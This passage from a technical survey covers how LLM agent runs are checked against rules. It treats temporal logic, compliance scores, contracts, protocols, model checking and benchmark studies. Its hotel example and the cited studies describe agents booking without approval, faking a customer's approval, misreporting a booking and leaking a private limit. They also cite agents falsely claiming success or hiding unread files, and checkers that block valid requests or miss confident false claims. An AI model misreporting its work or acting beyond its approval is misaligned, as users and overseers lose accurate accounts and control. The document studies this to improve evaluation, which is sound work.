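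A deadline turns this duty into a safety property. If the rule requires an answer within three events, a request followed by three events without an answer proves a violation. Anyone who wants to enforce a duty during the run should probably give it a deadline.

### Scoring a run against many rules

A real procedure has many rules, and some breaches are worse than others. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, built a language for writing such procedures and scoring traces against them. Each event is a tool call with four parts,

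$$c_i = (\text{name}, \text{arguments}, \text{result}, \text{position}),$$

and built-in tests cover whether the agent called a tool, how often, with which arguments, with what result and in what order. Rules can also range over data. To check a rule about every offer the agent booked, the program extracts the list of offers from the trace, puts each one into the formula and evaluates the resulting formulas one at a time. If the list is empty, a rule about "every" offer is automatically true.

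Small choices in these tests change the verdict. The built-in test that the first call to tool A came before the first call to tool B is false if the agent never called one of them, so it would fail an agent that sensibly decided not to proceed. The test also doesn't check what the calls returned. A rule that only requires the agent to ask its customer before booking would pass a run in which the customer said no and the agent booked anyway.

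Every rule $\kappa_i$ has a weight $w_i$. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that the run obeyed:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{\text{broken}} w_i}{\sum_{\text{all}} w_i}.$$

Elkoussy and Perez give rules about call counts and about the order of two calls a weight of 3, and rules about arguments stated in the prompt a weight of 1.5. Suppose the hotel procedure has one rule of each sort: book exactly once (3), get approval before booking (3), and ask for a refundable room (1.5). The run obeys only the first, so

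$$C = 1 - \frac{3 + 1.5}{3 + 3 + 1.5} = 0.4.$$

Adding an easy rule of weight 3, such as "search for hotels at least once", raises the score to 0.57 even if the agent behaves exactly as before. The score is useful for comparing runs against the same procedure, or as a training signal, which is another way Elkoussy and Perez use it. Deciding whether a booking was acceptable requires the list of broken rules.

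They tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure. The tools did simple arithmetic, so a program could compute the correct answer and the correct sequence of calls. Accuracy and compliance could differ widely in either direction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher average compliance score than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.87 against 0.74) but gave the right answer in only 43.3% of runs.

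It is less clear whether these faults were worth worrying about. The rules came from one reference run per task, so an agent breaks them if it makes harmless calls in a different order, or several at once. End-state scoring was designed to avoid comparing a run with one fixed sequence. The order of approval and payment does matter in a booking, but somebody has to decide which orders matter before the score is very informative.

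Because many of the rules are safety properties, the same program can stop a call before the agent makes it. Blocking a call that would break a rule, with a warning and a chance to try again, raised average compliance for five of the seven models. Ending the run after repeated violations worked less well and gave three of the models their lowest scores.

### Checking that an answer rests on what the agent read

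One rule in AgentLTL comes close to checking truthfulness. It requires every entity in the agent's answer to appear in a tool result:

$$\forall e \in \text{ent}(a): \; e \in \text{out}(\tau).$$

Here $\text{ent}(a)$ is the set of file paths, function names and similar items that a pattern matcher finds in the answer $a$, and $\text{out}(\tau)$ is the set of items in the tool results of trace $\tau$. An answer that passes the check is called "grounded".

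Elkoussy and Perez tried the rule on questions about where a function or class is defined in 16 Python code repositories. Three models, each with an ordinary prompt and a stricter one, produced 1,917 usable traces. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B gave a correct but ungrounded answer in 49.7% of runs and a correct, grounded one in none. The rule counts only files that the agent opened, but many runs took their answer from a directory listing, which is also evidence, so an ungrounded answer did not necessarily come from the model's memory.

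The stricter prompt told the models to answer only from files they had read, or refuse. Grounding rose, mostly because refusals contain no entities and so pass automatically. Under that prompt, 91.7% of Qwen3.5-397B's grounded runs were refusals.

A comparison with an LLM judge shows how much depends on the definition. DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the question, the trace and the answer, and decided whether the trace supported every factual claim. It agreed with the rule on 77.6% of traces, which sounds respectable. However, the rule called 20.9% of answers grounded and the judge only 6.4%, and two checks that both say "no" most of the time will often agree by luck. With those rates, unrelated verdicts would agree on

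$$0.209 \times 0.064 + 0.791 \times 0.936 \approx 75.4\%$$

of traces. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.776 - 0.754}{1 - 0.754} \approx 0.09.$$

The published figures also fix how the verdicts overlap, apart from rounding.

| | Judge: grounded | Judge: not grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: grounded | 2.5% | 18.5% |
| Rule: not grounded | 4% | 75% |

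In the table, about three in five of the answers the judge accepted had failed the rule. This doesn't support Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient, because it would then never accept an answer that fails the rule.

The two checks seem to measure different things. An agent can pass the rule by opening a file and saying a function is defined there, even if the function is somewhere else. The judge can flag that claim because nothing in the file supports it. But the judge can also be more lenient than the rule, because its instructions count any tool result as evidence, including a directory listing. Nobody labelled the traces by hand, so neither check has a known recall or false-alarm rate, and their disagreement alone can't show which is right more often.

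The hotel report at event 6 would probably pass a grounding rule. If the booking system returned a price of 195 and a field "refundable: false", then both "$195" and "refundable" occur in a tool result, even though the agent's claim is false.

### Contracts between an agent and its surroundings

AgentLTL's rules concern one agent and its tools, and Elkoussy and Perez note that they don't cover coordination between agents. When a second agent takes part, it also matters which side caused a failure. If the hotel's system leaves the refund terms out of its record, the buyer's agent can hardly be at fault for not checking them.

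Engineers of physical systems handle this with assume-guarantee contracts. An assumption $A$ states what an agent may expect from its surroundings, and a guarantee $G$ states what it must do in return. Xiao and colleagues adapt the idea in ContrAgent, a program that monitors tool calls. Other agents count as part of the surroundings. During a run, each contract has one of three values:

- IDLE: the surroundings have broken the assumption for good, so the contract no longer binds the agent.
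- FAIL: the agent has broken the guarantee for good, and the assumption may still hold.
- ACTIVE: neither has happened. A duty may still be waiting for the agent to fulfil it.

A rule such as "send a confirmation after each refund" stays ACTIVE during the run while the confirmation is missing. When the run ends, an unfulfilled duty like this changes to FAIL if the assumption held.

A careless assumption can excuse violations unrelated to it. Suppose a contract assumed that the hotel never raises a quote, and guaranteed that the buyer's agent books only with approval. When the hotel's agent raises its quote at event 3, the contract becomes IDLE, and the unapproved booking at event 5 no longer counts as a violation. The duty to get approval doesn't depend on the hotel's conduct, so it belongs in a separate contract with no assumption.

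Xiao and colleagues tested enforcement on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written operating procedures. Some tasks request actions the procedure permits, and others request actions it forbids. Gemini-2.5-Flash attempted 40 tasks in each of seven domains.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
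| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

The contracts blocked as much as the second model did, without its refusals of legitimate requests. The setting favours the contracts, because they are a translation of an explicit procedure that the benchmark supplies.

Their replay of old traces gives a better idea of the error rates. On 5,435 recorded runs in which 23 models did something forbidden, the same contracts had a recall of 75.1%. The false-alarm rate was below 1% for 19 of the models and never above 4.5%. Nearly all the misses came from forbidden behaviour that no contract covered. When the researchers supplied the true value of the most influential test, recall rose only to 75.4%. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, recall was 54.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the 98% in the live test. The live tasks may rarely have provoked the kind of violations found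 in the recorded runs.

Here too, a single rule can greatly change the result. Xiao and colleagues also wrote 37 rules from the τ²-bench policies and applied them to recorded runs. Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the domain. When all four attempts also had to follow every rule, the figure fell to 0% in all three domains. But 97% to 99% of its passing runs broke one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%, so in the best domain almost the whole drop came from a rule about formatting.

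A contract verdict applies to one agent in one run. In principle, contracts could also show that a group of agents is compatible, if each agent's assumptions follow from what the others guarantee. For example, if a buyer's agent assumes that every quote includes refund terms, the hotel's agent must guarantee them. Xiao and colleagues leave this kind of composition to future work.

### Protocols and commitments

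Researchers were designing agents that trade with one another long before language models could do it. They needed agents from different organisations to understand each other's messages, and some proposed to define a message by what its sender believes or intends. Other people can't inspect an agent's beliefs, so Munindar Singh argued for a social definition instead, in terms of public obligations. Singh, Pınar Yolum and others built protocols on commitments, which they write as

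$$C(\text{debtor}, \text{creditor}, \text{condition}, \text{result}).$$

The debtor owes the creditor the result once the condition holds. If a quote is a binding offer, event 1 commits the hotel to provide the room at $190 if the buyer accepts. Raising the price at event 3 then cancels that commitment without the buyer's consent. If a quote is only an invitation to negotiate, the hotel's agent has done nothing wrong. The words "we can offer $190" are ambiguous, but a protocol can define what a quote means, and both sides can check compliance with it from the messages alone.

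Keeping a commitment is a liveness duty unless the commitment has a deadline. Checking commitments also raises the practical question of who keeps the record. In *Kiko*, Christie, Singh and Chopra (2023) object that existing commitment-based approaches either rely on a central store or don't properly handle messages that arrive late or out of order.

Kiko uses a different kind of protocol, which specifies the values an agent must know before sending each message and the values the message sets. An agent may not send a message if any value it would set has already been set in the same transaction. The following table adapts the purchase protocol of Christie and colleagues to the hotel booking and adds two messages for the customer's approval.

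| Message | Sender | Needs | Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Buyer's agent | nothing | ID, room |
| Quote | Hotel's agent | ID, room | price |
| Forward | Buyer's agent | ID, room, price | question |
| Approve | Customer | ID, room, price, question | approval |
| Buy | Buyer's agent | ID, room, price, approval | outcome |
| Reject | Buyer's agent | ID, price | outcome |

The order follows without any formula about time. The buyer's agent can't send Buy at event 5 because it lacks the approval. Its sentence at event 4 has no effect, since only the customer's message sets that value. The hotel's agent can't raise the price for the same ID because its first quote already set that price. The leak at event 2 can't happen either, because there is no field for the private limit. A protocol with counter-offers would make a leak possible again, since a counter-offer of exactly $200 would reveal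 a good deal about the limit.

In Kiko, a software adapter sits between each agent's decisions and the network. It offers the agent only the messages that are possible at that moment, and checks completed messages against the agent's history before sending them. If an agent tries to buy and reject at once, the adapter sends neither message. Christie and colleagues prove that agents built this way comply with the protocol and can still carry out every course of events it permits. The guarantee covers the messages an agent sends through the adapter, but not a separate email or the reasons for accepting a bad price. A hotel using different software could still send an invalid second quote.

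The protocol itself can be faulty. *Langshaw* (Singh, Christie and Chopra, 2024) describes a language in which designers state who has authority over each value (its "sayso") and which actions conflict. Before any agent runs, a program determines whether the protocol is safe, meaning that two agents can never perform conflicting actions at the same time, and live, meaning that every transaction can reach completion.

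In the purchase example, the buyer may accept or reject a quote, but not both, and a delivery conflicts with a rejection. If the designer forgets to rule out rejecting after accepting, the buyer can accept, the seller can instruct the shipper, and the buyer can then reject just as the shipper delivers. The check finds this possibility in the protocol's text. It does not show how a particular buyer will behave, and a buyer that never replies can still leave a live protocol unfinished.

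Little of this work has reached language-model agents so far. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that formal verification is well established for older multi-agent systems, but reports no known earlier work connecting it to whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. Its software checks individual messages during the run, which takes less computation than exploring every possible state but proves less.

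### Model checking a protocol before it runs

When agents share files, machines or other resources, the typical danger is deadlock, in which each agent waits for another. A deadlock may occur only under rare timing, so hundreds of deadlock-free traces don't rule it out. A model checker can search every possible order of events in a description of the protocol.

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model checker to design protocols for language-model agents. Claude Opus 4.6 reads a task description and lists the agents, shared resources and message channels. It then writes each agent's steps in a formal language that translates into TLA+, a notation for concurrent systems. The checker looks for deadlocks, two agents using an exclusive resource at once, and resources still in use or messages still unread at the end. When it finds a problem, it returns the exact sequence of events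 that leads there, and Claude revises the steps.

The first version passed on 30 of 48 tasks, and the other 18 passed after at most four repairs. Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repair attempts. In one recurring pattern, a coordinating agent stopped after the expected number of messages, while another agent, whose tool call had failed, was about to send one more. A designer could easily overlook this, but the checker finds it automatically. The largest protocol had 7.7 million states, and each check took less than a minute.

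These proofs hold only within limits, such as at most three waiting messages per channel. When the search took too long, some repairs simplified the protocol, so it no longer described everything the task required. Xia and colleagues also don't check liveness. A reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting a draft, so a correct protocol would fail a rule that every run must finish.

The larger limitation is that the proof covers only the protocol, and the agents are language models that receive it in their prompts and may not follow it. During the run, a monitor rejects messages and resources that the protocol doesn't include, but it doesn't enforce the order of steps. On 15 tasks with both a verified and an unverified protocol, verification reduced the share of runs that got stuck from 31.1% to 14.1%. The verified protocols contain no deadlock within their limits, so the runs that still got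 stuck show that agents can depart from a correct plan.

Stricter enforcement left fewer runs stuck but lowered task success. In a comparison over all 48 tasks with GPT-5-mini, 4.5% of runs got stuck when a mediator handled every shared resource for the agents, compared with 8.8% under the lighter monitor. But only 44.7% of runs with the mediator met every objective, compared with 81.5% under the monitor, because the mediator couldn't adapt when a tool failed.

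For the hotel booking, a designer could add "no booking before approval" to the properties the checker tests. If the protocol passed, agents that followed it would never book early. Someone would still have to check the trace to see whether the buyer's agent followed the protocol.

### What the trace has to record

Methods that read a trace depend on what the trace records. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied temporal rules to recorded runs from agent-security benchmarks and found that the recordings rarely include approvals and never include times. A rule that requires an earlier approval therefore flags nearly every risky action, much as a list of risky tool names would.

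To check the hotel rules, we need a trace that records the customer's approval as a separate event, along with the offer it refers to. The trace must also record the sender and recipient of each message, and the arguments and results of the booking call, including the refund terms. It must show the order of events across all agents, which separate logs may not do if their clocks are unsynchronised.

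The result also depends on the source of each entry. Xiao and colleagues assume that the surrounding software reports events faithfully. If the buyer's agent could write to the approval log, its false claim at event 4 would count as an approval and the booking would pass.

When agents serve different principals, there may be no complete trace. In the hotel example, only the buyer's side can see the approval log, and it may never learn that the hotel's minimum was $120. Each side can check only the rules whose events appear in its own record, unless they agree to share more or trust a third party with both logs.

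Even a full recording has to be converted into a list of events, and there can be more than one way to convert it. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a rule that no agent may acquire a resource twice without a release in between. Suppose an agent acquires a file and delegates the work to a subagent, which also acquires the file. One log might record the parent's release before the subagent starts, and another after it finishes. The first log satisfies the rule and the second violates it, although both describe the same run. Designers therefore have to specify how a run is translated into a log as carefully as they specify the rule.

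Rules can't detect events outside the chosen vocabulary. Barke and Murali describe an agent that reads an email, leaks a password and sends a reply. A rule that covers only reading and replying does not flag the leak. One remedy is to forbid every action that the rules don't explicitly permit, but this also blocks harmless actions that nobody thought to permit.

Free text is harder, because someone must decide which sentences count as which events. Searching the messages to the hotel for "200" would be as unreliable as searching the final report for "refundable". A language model would do better, but its mistakes then carry over into a verdict that looks exact. Suppose it wrongly finds a leak in 2% of harmless messages. If the errors are independent, a rule against leaks will flag

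$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

of sound conversations with ten messages.

The rules usually start as ordinary language too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The survey rates the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low, so the exact range may not hold elsewhere, but the result is still a good reason for a person to review any formula a model wrote.

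*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that actions that are acceptable one by one can add up to a forbidden result, and that some violations appear only when one compares several runs. Suppose the buyer's agent may answer "yes" or "no" when the hotel's agent asks whether a price is within budget. One answer reveals little, but after "yes" to $199 and $200 and "no" to $201, the hotel's agent can work out the limit. A rule over the whole trace could cap the number of such answers, but a guard that checks one message at a time would let them all through.

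## Do passing runs follow their instructions and report truthfully?

Most agents already have a first version of the rules needed to check their runs. The prompt contains the company's policy and procedures, and a schema lists the arguments that each tool accepts. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that turns this material into a specification and checks traces against it.

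### Extracting rules from an agent's prompt

AgentPex first converts traces from different systems into one format, which contains the agent's standing instructions, the tool schemas and the messages in order, including tool calls and results. A language model then reads the instructions and schemas and extracts four kinds of rule, using a separate request for each:

- Output rules limit what the agent writes, such as "do not give subjective recommendations or comments".
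- Ordering rules connect two or more actions, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing the account.
- Forbidden sequences are pairs of tool calls that must never follow each other.
- Argument rules set the types and limits of the values that the agent passes to a tool.

The model is allowed to extract only rules that the text explicitly states. It found 68 output rules and 36 ordering rules for the airline agent in τ²-bench. AgentPex also uses the customer's request to predict which tool calls the agent should make and how the database should look at the end.

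In the last stage, an LLM judge checks the trace against each group of rules and gives a score from 0 to 100. If $S_i$ is the score for group $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, the overall score is

$$S = \min\left(\min_{c \,\in\, \text{critical}} S_c,\; \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right),$$

so high marks elsewhere can't hide a failure in a critical group. Unlike a temporal formula, the judge can apply a rule about tone or meaning, but it can also misread the trace.

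Suppose the buyer's agent in the hotel example has the prompt "Pay at most $200 a night. Book only a refundable room, and get the customer's approval first." Extraction would produce rules about the price, the refund terms and getting approval before booking, and the run breaks the last two. But the prompt doesn't tell the agent to keep its limit secret or to report truthfully, because a human negotiator would take both for granted. An extractor that accepts only rules stated in the prompt would therefore produce none against the leak or the two false statements.

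Some written rules are too vague to check. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audits a deployed agent whose prompt asked for "gently challenging" questions and warned against automatically validating what the user said. The agent challenged the user in 1.2% of its turns and validated the user in 51.7%. It did better on a countable rule, keeping 72% of its replies within two sentences. One suggested remedy is to replace the vague rule with a countable one, such as at most one affirming clause per turn. However, an agent could obey that rule and remain just as agreeable.

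Other rules depend on facts that the agent never sees. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent sharing a document when the document's intended use or the recipient's identity is recorded only in another company system. Someone reading the prompt and the trace could not then tell that the agent had broken the policy.

### When does a broken rule matter?

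Sharma and colleagues ran AgentPex on 424 τ²-bench traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, with GPT-5 mini as extractor and judge. Claude had a perfect benchmark reward in 58 traces, and AgentPex found at least one broken rule in 48 of them (83%).

In one of the 58 runs, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to find the conflicting ones and cancel them. The agent cancelled the right two. AgentPex gave the run 85 out of 100 because the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message four times, made remarks such as "itinerary now makes more sense", and did not look up the reservations again afterwards, a step in the plan AgentPex had predicted. None of this appears to have harmed the customer.

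Of the 723 violations in all 140 Claude traces, both passing and failing, 449 broke the rule against putting text and a tool call in one message. Nearly every passing Claude 3.7 run in the study by Xiao and colleagues broke the same formatting rule. GPT-4.1 broke it 29 times and o4-mini never did. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many of the 48 traces would still have a violation if this rule were excluded, so we can't tell from the 83% how many passing runs had a serious fault.

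The length of the rule list also matters. If all 104 output and ordering rules applied to every run, and an agent followed each one 99% of the time independently, it would break at least one in

$$1 - 0.99^{104} \approx 65\%$$

of runs. Many rules don't apply to a given request, so the real effect is smaller, but a longer list will still make the same agent look worse.

Counting only executed tool calls that break the benchmark's policy gives a much lower figure. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), an LLM judge found such calls in 9.7% of τ²-bench runs. That figure includes both failing and passing runs, so it isn't directly comparable with the 83%.

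Passing runs can also break rules that aren't about formatting. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) checked telecom support runs against a rubric that two of them had first drafted independently. It covered identifying the customer, diagnosing the fault before trying to fix it, getting consent, applying corrections in the right order and testing the result. In runs with the right outcome, an agent using GPT 5.4 passed 86.4% of the applicable checks, but it passed all of them in only 35.4% of those runs.

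Critics of process checks can reply that many of these deviations are harmless. In one AgentPex trace, the agent added $248 and $259 itself, although its instructions required a calculator tool. It got the correct total, $507, and saved a tool call. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour can look like a feature.

A checker can also be stricter than the policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes one that required an exact word of confirmation even though the customer had clearly agreed. It also required a new formal offer of insurance after the customer had already declined it. In both cases, the checker blocked a valid request.

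Some violations matter even when the outcome is good. An agent that changes an account without checking who is asking can't know that the customer is genuine, even if they turn out to be. AgentPex found seven cases of skipped authentication, all with o4-mini. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in its title for runs that skip a required check and reach the right result by luck. Skipping an identity check exposes someone to a risk that the agent could have ruled out, whereas writing to the customer while calling a tool usually doesn't, unless the surrounding software loses the message.

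Somebody who knows why a rule exists has to decide whether it is binding or only advice. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that searches a product catalogue before fetching an item, although its contract permits only a direct fetch. The product description is correct either way. The workflow's owner decides whether the extra search is acceptable and records the decision in the test case. Prompts rarely separate binding rules from advice, so a list of rules extracted from a prompt won't separate them either.

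The human validation of AgentPex doesn't fully answer this question. Reviewers confirmed all 13 output-rule violations they sampled from telecom runs, but even if a fifth of all flags were wrong, a sample of 13 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. They also found that the prompt fully supported nine of ten sampled rules, while the tenth lacked a condition. Reviewers checked whether the rule existed and whether the agent broke it, but not whether the violation mattered.

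### Comparing statements with evidence

An evaluator can check truthfulness without a rule in the prompt, because the trace often contains both the agent's statement and the evidence against it. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses this in Procedure-Aware Evaluation, a method that divides an agent's actions into reading information, changing something and communicating, then checks four pairs for consistency.

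| Check | What it compares | Example from a hotel booking |
|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | Data the agent read and data it reported | The booking record says the room is non-refundable, but the agent reports a refundable one. |
| Policy faithfulness | The policy and the agent's statements about it | The agent wrongly tells the customer that its instructions require a non-refundable room. |
| Policy compliance | The policy and the agent's actions | The agent books without the required approval. |
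| Execution consistency | Actions the agent claimed and actions it executed | The agent reports a booking but never called the booking tool. |

The policy-faithfulness and execution-consistency examples are invented variations, since the original run contains no false statement about policy and does contain a booking call.

Execution consistency also applies to the two false statements in the original run. At event 4, the buyer's agent writes "my customer approved". This implies that it asked the customer and got an answer, so the checker looks for that exchange or an entry in the approval log. The claim fails because the checker finds neither. At event 6, the agent reports a refundable booking. If the checker reduces this to "the agent made a booking", the claim passes because the booking call exists. To catch the false statement, the checker must keep the word "refundable" and compare it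 with the terms of the booking.

The leak at event 2 passes both the data check and the execution check because the agent's limit really is $200. The message would be a violation only if a rule prohibited disclosing that limit.

### How many successes were corrupt?

Cao and colleagues call a run a corrupt success if the benchmark passes it but it fails at least one of six checks. Four are the consistency checks, and the other two ask whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes and answered the user's questions. If $U$ is the benchmark's verdict and each $I_j$ is 1 for a passed check and 0 for a failed one, the gated verdict is

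$$U' = U \times \prod_{j=1}^{6} I_j.$$

Three models each attempted every airline and retail task in τ-bench four times. GPT-5 judged the runs using the policy, the expected outcome and the full transcript. In the table, pass^4 is the chance that all four runs of a task succeed.

| Model and domain | Success rate, before and after gating | Corrupt share of successes | Pass^4, before and after gating |
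|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% → 58% | 27% | 58% → 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% → 44% | 27% | 44% → 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% → 27% | 56% | 31% → 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% → 30% | 38% | 28% → 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% → 16% | 76% | 46% → 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% → 9% | 78% | 18% → 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, and gated pass^4 was 2% to 24%. On retail tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi before gating but lower afterwards.

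Some of the faults would have real consequences. Kimi moved a customer to the correct flight but said the second leg left at 5 p.m., when the tool had returned 11 p.m. Mistral quoted a total of $282 where the tool results implied $542, an error that a required calculator could have prevented. Others were minor. Kimi, for example, told a customer that basic economy tickets couldn't be modified, without mentioning the exception for cabin upgrades. The gate scores all these runs zero, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores severity. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), a compliance benchmark for multi-agent systems, also combines success and compliance into one score, but it reports each separately as well and weights the violations.

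Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt. They confirmed 30 of 32 for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for Kimi and 60 of 63 for Mistral, an overall precision of 95%. They did not review the successes that the judge had left unflagged, so their review doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. This matters especially for GPT-5, which judged its own runs and had the best results. If it judged them leniently, the missed violations would be in the unflagged runs.

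The review also exposed faults in the benchmark. In one run, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy didn't allow the agent to cancel or change. The agent correctly refused and offered a new booking. The customer accepted, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book it. The judge recorded the booking as an unexecuted action. If the agent had made the booking, which the policy permitted, the benchmark would have failed it for changing the database. The agent did commit a real violation earlier in the run, when it started a transfer to a human after the customer had explicitly refused one.

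### When the report claims success and the database disagrees

Corrupt successes reach the right final state through a faulty process. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for a run in which the agent claims to have completed the task but the final state is wrong. The benchmark catches these runs, but a company using the agent may miss them because it has no reference database with the correct outcome.

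Advani examined 9,876 τ²-bench runs from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent falsely claimed success. These false successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated user can also operate a device and see whether a fix worked. The user's ability to check may discourage false claims, but 15 false successes in a single domain are not enough evidence to establish this.

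A program assigned the false-success labels by searching each failed run's final message for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled", without comparing the claim with the tool calls. An agent that cancelled the wrong booking and truthfully reported the cancellation could therefore count as a false success. The label reliably means that the agent sounded finished when the task had failed, but not necessarily that it claimed an action it never took.

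AppWorld provides a more direct signal, because an agent can record "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes. Advani kept only the two agent architectures that sometimes recorded a failure, running on models from 2024 such as GPT-4o. In failed runs where these agents recorded a status, they claimed success 75.8% of the time. That share falls to about 49% if the 1,042 runs that stopped without recording anything also count as failures. The record is worse for a user relying on the agents' claims, since 1,425 of the 2,014 runs in which they claimed success (71%) had failed.

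LLM judges were poor at finding false successes in τ²-bench. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random true success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. None of the five judges, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, scored above 0.65 with any of the prompts, even when given the full task specification. A simple classifier trained on words and word pairs reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence of completion.

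The study also reports that by flagging 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. Since recall equals precision times the share of runs flagged, divided by the share that are faulty, the published precision figures imply that the two methods faced very different mixtures of runs:

$$\text{classifier: } \frac{0.50 \times 0.10}{0.72} \approx 7\% \text{ faulty}, \qquad \text{judge: } \frac{0.58 \times 0.10}{0.13} \approx 45\% \text{ faulty}.$$

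When 45% of runs are faulty, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of all runs can find only 22% of the faulty ones. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of runs that are faulty, so it is better evidence that the judges did poorly. Advani's AppWorld test of judges is less informative, because the judges had to separate two groups of runs that had both failed, and a judge that correctly rejected every run would have done no better than chance.

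A transcript can look normal even when the agent has broken policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that some τ²-bench tools will carry out any well-formed request, including one that the policy forbids. The tool then returns a normal result, and the agent reports it. On the airline tasks in that study, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without a visible warning.

A final-state check catches such a failure without interpreting the text. It can't catch the 5 p.m. flight or a leaked price limit, but a check of the trace can. Because each check can catch failures that the other can miss, a tester who has a reference state should use both.

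Without a reference state, a tester can still compare the agent's claims with its tool calls. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this for twelve newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They asked agents to review sets of files. A program counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool result. An LLM judge then compared the agent's report with the list of unread files.

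Smyth and colleagues found that agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agents either falsely reported a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. In runs with a false claim, agents missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% in runs where they opened every file. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce this behaviour, so the rates won't apply to every kind of work.

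### What carries over to several agents

τ-bench and τ²-bench pair one agent with a simulated user, and AppWorld's coding agents work for one person. The simulated user has no principal to betray, and nobody scores its conduct. The rates of corrupt and false success therefore don't show how often agents in a team or a negotiation behave this way. The comparisons themselves can carry over if the tester has the right records.

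A false statement can do more damage when another agent acts on it. In one run that Cao and colleagues examined, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed regular membership, but wrote "Gold member" in its summary for the human who took over. The benchmark passed the run because the database was unchanged. If a second agent had received that summary instead, it could have granted compensation the customer wasn't entitled to.

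Smyth and colleagues provide some direct evidence on teams. When they required six models to delegate work to subagents, more runs covered every file, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, didn't disclose the gap. The program pooled what the lead agent and its subagents had read, so the count alone doesn't show whether a lead agent repeated a subagent's false report or made up its own. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's acknowledgment, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

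Extracting rules from each agent's prompt may also miss rules that apply to the whole workflow, such as the review requirements and authority limits that *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) discusses. Someone has to specify those for the team.

When agents act for different principals, one may be unable to check what the other reports. The hotel's agent, for example, can't check "my customer approved" against an approval log that only the buyer's side can see. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes that each handoff between agents list verified facts, unverified hypotheses and known gaps separately, and that the receiving agent not treat a hypothesis as a fact without independent evidence. The hotel's agent would then treat the approval as unverified until it received a confirmation that the buyer's agent could not have written. Song doesn't test the proposal in a controlled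 experiment.

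## What does comparing related runs reveal?

To find out whether a hotel's price depends on the customer's private limit, a tester has to run the negotiation again with a different limit and compare the quotes. Software testers have used this kind of comparison since the 1990s, mostly on programs that give the same output every time. An agent's output can change between identical runs, so the comparison needs more care.

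### Testing without knowing the right answer

Metamorphic testing began as a way to learn more from tests that a program had already passed. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed that testers usually ignore such tests and proposed building new ones from them, on the assumption that the program still has a fault. One of their examples is a program that finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Because of a bug, it skips an entry whenever it moves to the upper half. When it searches the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 for 25, it correctly returns position 6. The tester then searches for the neighbours, 18 and 40, and the program fails to find either.

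In that case the tester can read the right positions off the list. In a large network, checking that a route between two points is the shortest is impractical. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from $a$ to $b$ must equal the shortest distance from $b$ to $a$. If a program returns two different distances, at least one is wrong. The tester compares only the distances because different routes can be equally short.

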